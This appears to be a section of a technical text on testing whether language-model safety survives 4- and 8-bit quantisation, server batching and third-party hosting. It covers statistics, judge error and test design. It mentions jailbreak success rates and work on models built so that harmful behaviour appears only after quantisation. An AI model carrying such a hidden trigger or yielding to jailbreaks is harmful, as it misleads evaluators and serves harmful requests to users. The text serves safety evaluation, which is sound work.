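The earlier sections are mostly about whether a running network keeps a property that covers every input in a given set. Nobody has such a property for the safety of a large language model, because nobody can write down the set of allowed outputs. Developers want the model not to help with serious harm, but whether a reply helps depends on what the reply means, who is asking and what that person could easily find elsewhere.

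Developers instead measure a language model's safety by sending it test prompts and reporting how often it fails. Safety is preserved if the deployed version fails no more often than the version they tested. The reference is also different, since it is another finite-precision program, usually the same model with 16-bit weights. Most tests in this section grade a deployed model. The judge, which is the person or program that decides whether a reply is a failure, is the tool that needs checking.

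### One model before and after quantisation

Many people run language models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights to save memory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's safety test of its own open model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. The prompts come from 1,500 human-written conversations about 15 kinds of harm, and about half of them try to get around the model's safety training. Another language model judged the replies. A reply to a harmful request passed if Beam refused or helped with something safer instead. The pass rate was 88.9% with 16 bits, 89.7% with 8 bits and 88.5% with 4 bits.

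Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found larger changes. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. According to the judge, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time in its original form and 24.2% with 4 bits. In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them in its original form and 34.8% with 4 bits. With 4 bits it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

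In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In seven of those, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while ordinary measures of text quality stayed level or improved. A second judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and the findings did not change.

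Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that every method they tried made two 7-billion-parameter models less safe, even with 8 bits.

| Study | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | No significant change | No significant change |
| Kaya | No significant change | One model worse, one refused more, one unchanged |
| Kadadekar | Refusal rate moved by at most 2.6 points | Large losses with AWQ and GPTQ, at most 2.7 points with Q4_K_M |
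| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2 with AWQ | Attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time, up from 29.8% | 42.4%, up from 29.8% |

The studies disagree even about a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar reports that its refusals fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and a 5-point drop in compliance with GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and may have used different software to quantise the model. Both found little change with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format often used on laptops.

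Kaya's control experiments suggest why the results vary so much. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among nearby weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the effects on refusal averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors scaled the effect, and reversing their sign seemed to reverse it. The change in behaviour therefore depended on the particular rounding errors and not just their size. Two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently, so a benchmark has to test the exact file that people will run. Kaya also cites work showing that someone can deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation, which a test of the original model would miss.

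### Why the same weights answer differently on different servers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains this. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests normally returns exactly the same answers, so the cause is usually not the one described earlier, parallel units adding to a shared total as they finish.

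The variation comes from the set of requests. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch grows when the server is busy. With a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program may split one sum among several cores and then combine the parts. Splitting the sum changes the order of additions, and therefore the rounding.

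Suppose a language model scores "Sorry" at 20.01 and "Sure" at 20.00 as the first word of a reply. A rounding difference of 0.02 can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. Other people's requests can affect the rounding, so they are part of the deployment environment, even though neither the user nor the tester controls them.

Thinking Machines' remedy is batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs without such code and a 100% match with it, with an overhead of about 34% in speed or computation.

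Few of these differences affect safety. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), Kadadekar asked three small models the same questions under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety results, but a manual review of 63 candidates confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspicious cases from safety and ordinary tests. Of these, 22 changed again with standard server software, and none did with batch-invariant code.

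Quantisation can make the effect of batching much larger. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, sent 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B twice, in batches of eight, and shuffled the requests the second time. Only one refusal label changed at 16-bit precision, compared with 35 under LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that also rounds the numbers passing between layers. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the refusal rate was similar in both orders, but the label for a single prompt was unreliable.

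*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can also change a language model's replies, even at temperature 0, especially if the model reasons at length before answering.

Servers also differ in two ways unrelated to rounding. First, each operator chooses the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Before any quantisation, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 0.3% of the time in Chen and colleagues' ordinary test and 29.8% of the time when they changed these settings. Quantising to 4 bits added only 12.6 points to the higher figure. Second, each server wraps the conversation in a chat template, which marks who wrote what, so two servers with identical weights can give the model different input text. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of testing the open model Kimi K2 on that server program,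 advises using only copies of the model with updated templates.

### Do provider checks measure safety?

Many companies may sell access to the same open model, and customers can't see how each one runs it. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, tests the model's providers with its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test checks how each provider's copy calls tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. One score measures how closely the copy matches Moonshot's own service in when it calls a tool, and another measures how often the calls have the right format. In November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls in the test and the provider Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* gives a rough pass mark of 0.73 for the first score, which allows large differences from Moonshot's service.

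These scores measure whether a provider's copy behaves like the original on one kind of task. A provider could pass even if its copy refused fewer harmful requests than the original. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer verifier whose tests include images, long answers, tool calls and programming. These tests are useful for finding faulty software, but none measures refusals.

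*Model Equality Testing* (2024) offers a more general check of whether a provider is serving the reference model. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and the reference model, and measures the distance between the two sets. The tester then pools the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, measuring the distance each time. If hardly any random split gives a distance as large as the original one, the provider is probably serving something different. The test needs only the text of the answers, so it works on a service that reveals nothing else.

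*DiFR* (2025) describes another test of this kind, which takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted copy. The test finds where the provider's tokens rank among those the trusted copy might have chosen. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

Both tests check whether a provider's copy of a model gives the same answers as the original, with the same probabilities. If the probabilities matched exactly, the copy's failure rate would match too. But a test can easily miss a difference that appears only in rare harmful replies, especially with ordinary prompts, so a copy that passes may still be less safe. A copy that refuses more harmful requests than the original also differs from it, so failing doesn't mean that a copy is less safe. To measure safety, the tester has to send harmful prompts and judge the replies.

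### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the original model fails on 1% of prompts and the deployed version on 1.5%. That is a 50% increase in harmful replies, but a small test would probably miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, a tester who uses separate random prompts for each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005²

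which is about 7,700 prompts per version.

If a test of 3,000 prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass every prompt about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 harmful replies.

Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that safety was preserved, because a small test rarely finds one. The tester has to choose the largest acceptable increase beforehand and show that the real increase is smaller. Kaya counted two versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. That limit is reasonable for failure rates near 20%, but at 1% it would allow a sixfold increase.

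In Reflection's test, failures rose from 11.1% to 11.5% with 4 bits. By its description, the test used between 1,050 and 2,250 harmful requests. If each request counts once and the two versions' results are independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. The observed increase is well within that margin, so the result is consistent with no real increase, but also with one of 1 or 2 points.

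### What paired prompts gain

Sending the same prompts to the original and quantised models makes the comparison more precise, because prompts that are hard for both no longer add noise. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't. If quantisation has no effect on the failure rate, either model is equally likely to be the one that fails on each of these prompts.

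In Kaya's jailbreak test, the original and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B behaved differently on 67 of 400 prompts. Only the original complied on 54 of these, and only the 4-bit version complied on the other 13. If each version were equally likely to be the one that complied, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests. Because both versions received the same prompts, the difference between their compliance rates has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if each had received a separate set of 400. Matching that precision with separate sets would take about 1,200 prompts per version.

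The gain depends on how often the versions fail on the same prompts. The table shows the number needed to tell 1% from 1.5%.

| Share of the original's failures that recur | Only the original fails | Only the deployed version fails | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each version | | | 7,700 per version |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4,700 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2,800 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 1,600 |

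Paired results also expose changes that cancel out in the overall rate. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantised the memory in which a model keeps intermediate results for the text so far. With this memory at 3 bits, Mistral-7B refused 63.5% of 520 harmful requests, slightly more than the original's 63.1%, but it complied with about 17% of the requests that the original had refused. This version would pass a test that requires an equal failure rate, but a developer who had checked particular dangerous requests on the original could no longer rely on those checks.

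Not every changed answer is evidence of an effect, though. In the first test, Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but no rate changed significantly. A benchmark should therefore include a comparison with a version that ought to behave the same, to show how many changes to expect from tiny numerical differences alone.

Answers to the same prompt, or to rewordings of it, are not independent, so counting each as a separate prompt makes a result look more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

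### When the judge is wrong

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. If it instead catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, true failure rates of 1% and 1.5% are measured as 1.8% and 2.2%. The number of separate prompts needed per version then rises from 7,700 to about 19,600.

Testing more prompts can make up for judge errors that are equally common in both versions, but not for errors that change with quantisation. If the 4-bit version phrases its refusals differently and the judge flags 1.5% of safe replies instead of 1%, the measured failure rate rises by about half a percentage point, which is as large as the effect the test was meant to detect, even though the model is no more harmful.

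Abbas and colleagues show how such errors arise. They began with a common method that counts a reply as a refusal if its opening contains one of 30 phrases. On 90 replies that two people had labelled, it found only a third of the refusals. It missed some because one family of models used curly apostrophes, which didn't match the straight ones in the list. Abbas and colleagues deliberately included many such failures in the sample, so the method does better on typical replies.

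With the list repaired, refusals across eight small models fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues then used the human labels to correct for the remaining errors, and estimate that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful replies rose by 2.6. This assumes that, among replies that got the same combination of verdicts from the automatic judges, the share that is really harmful doesn't depend on the number of bits. They had too few human labels to test the assumption, and if that share shifted by 2.6 points, the estimated rise in harmful replies could disappear or double.

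The size of Kaya's result for Qwen2.5-3B also depends on who judges the replies. Harmful continuations increased by 6.2 points by the automatic judge's labels and by 19.4 points by human labels, with an interval from 6 to 33. Kaya was the only human judge but didn't know which version had produced each reply. Kaya stopped each reply after 128 tokens, and the human and automatic labels often differed for replies that had begun to comply before the cutoff.

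Reflection's judge agreed with the majority of three human labels on 91.5% of 600 replies. This is good agreement, but the 8.5% disagreement rate is close to the 11% failure rate the judge was measuring. Human checks are most useful on replies where the two versions got different labels, because only these affect the measured difference. Kaya labelled all of these in the first test, plus a random sample of the others to look for failures the judge had missed in both versions.

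### Prompts unlike real use

A failure rate depends on the mix of prompts in the test, and a different mix can even reverse the direction of a change. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful when Kaya wrote the start of its replies, but its compliance on the jailbreaks fell by 2.3 points, which is not significant. A single score over both sets would hide this difference, so a benchmark should report results for each kind of prompt separately.

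Test sets also leave out much of what people ask. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) notes that most studies of quantisation and safety use English prompts. Those studies would not detect a model that still refuses harmful requests in English after quantisation but no longer does so reliably in another language.

Real conversations are a more representative source, but harmful requests are rare in them. Reflection ran Beam on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and Beam refused 2.3% of them. This is useful for checking for excessive refusals, but it can't measure how often Beam helps with harmful requests in real use, because the collection's makers had already removed toxic prompts.

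People who want harmful help can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. At 1.5% per attempt, it would be 78%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some prompts work far better than others and an attacker learns from failures. Sending each prompt once is therefore a poor way to measure the risk from a persistent attacker. Reflection's multi-turn conversations are closer to a persistent attack, but people wrote them in advance, so the requests can't adapt to the deployed version's replies.
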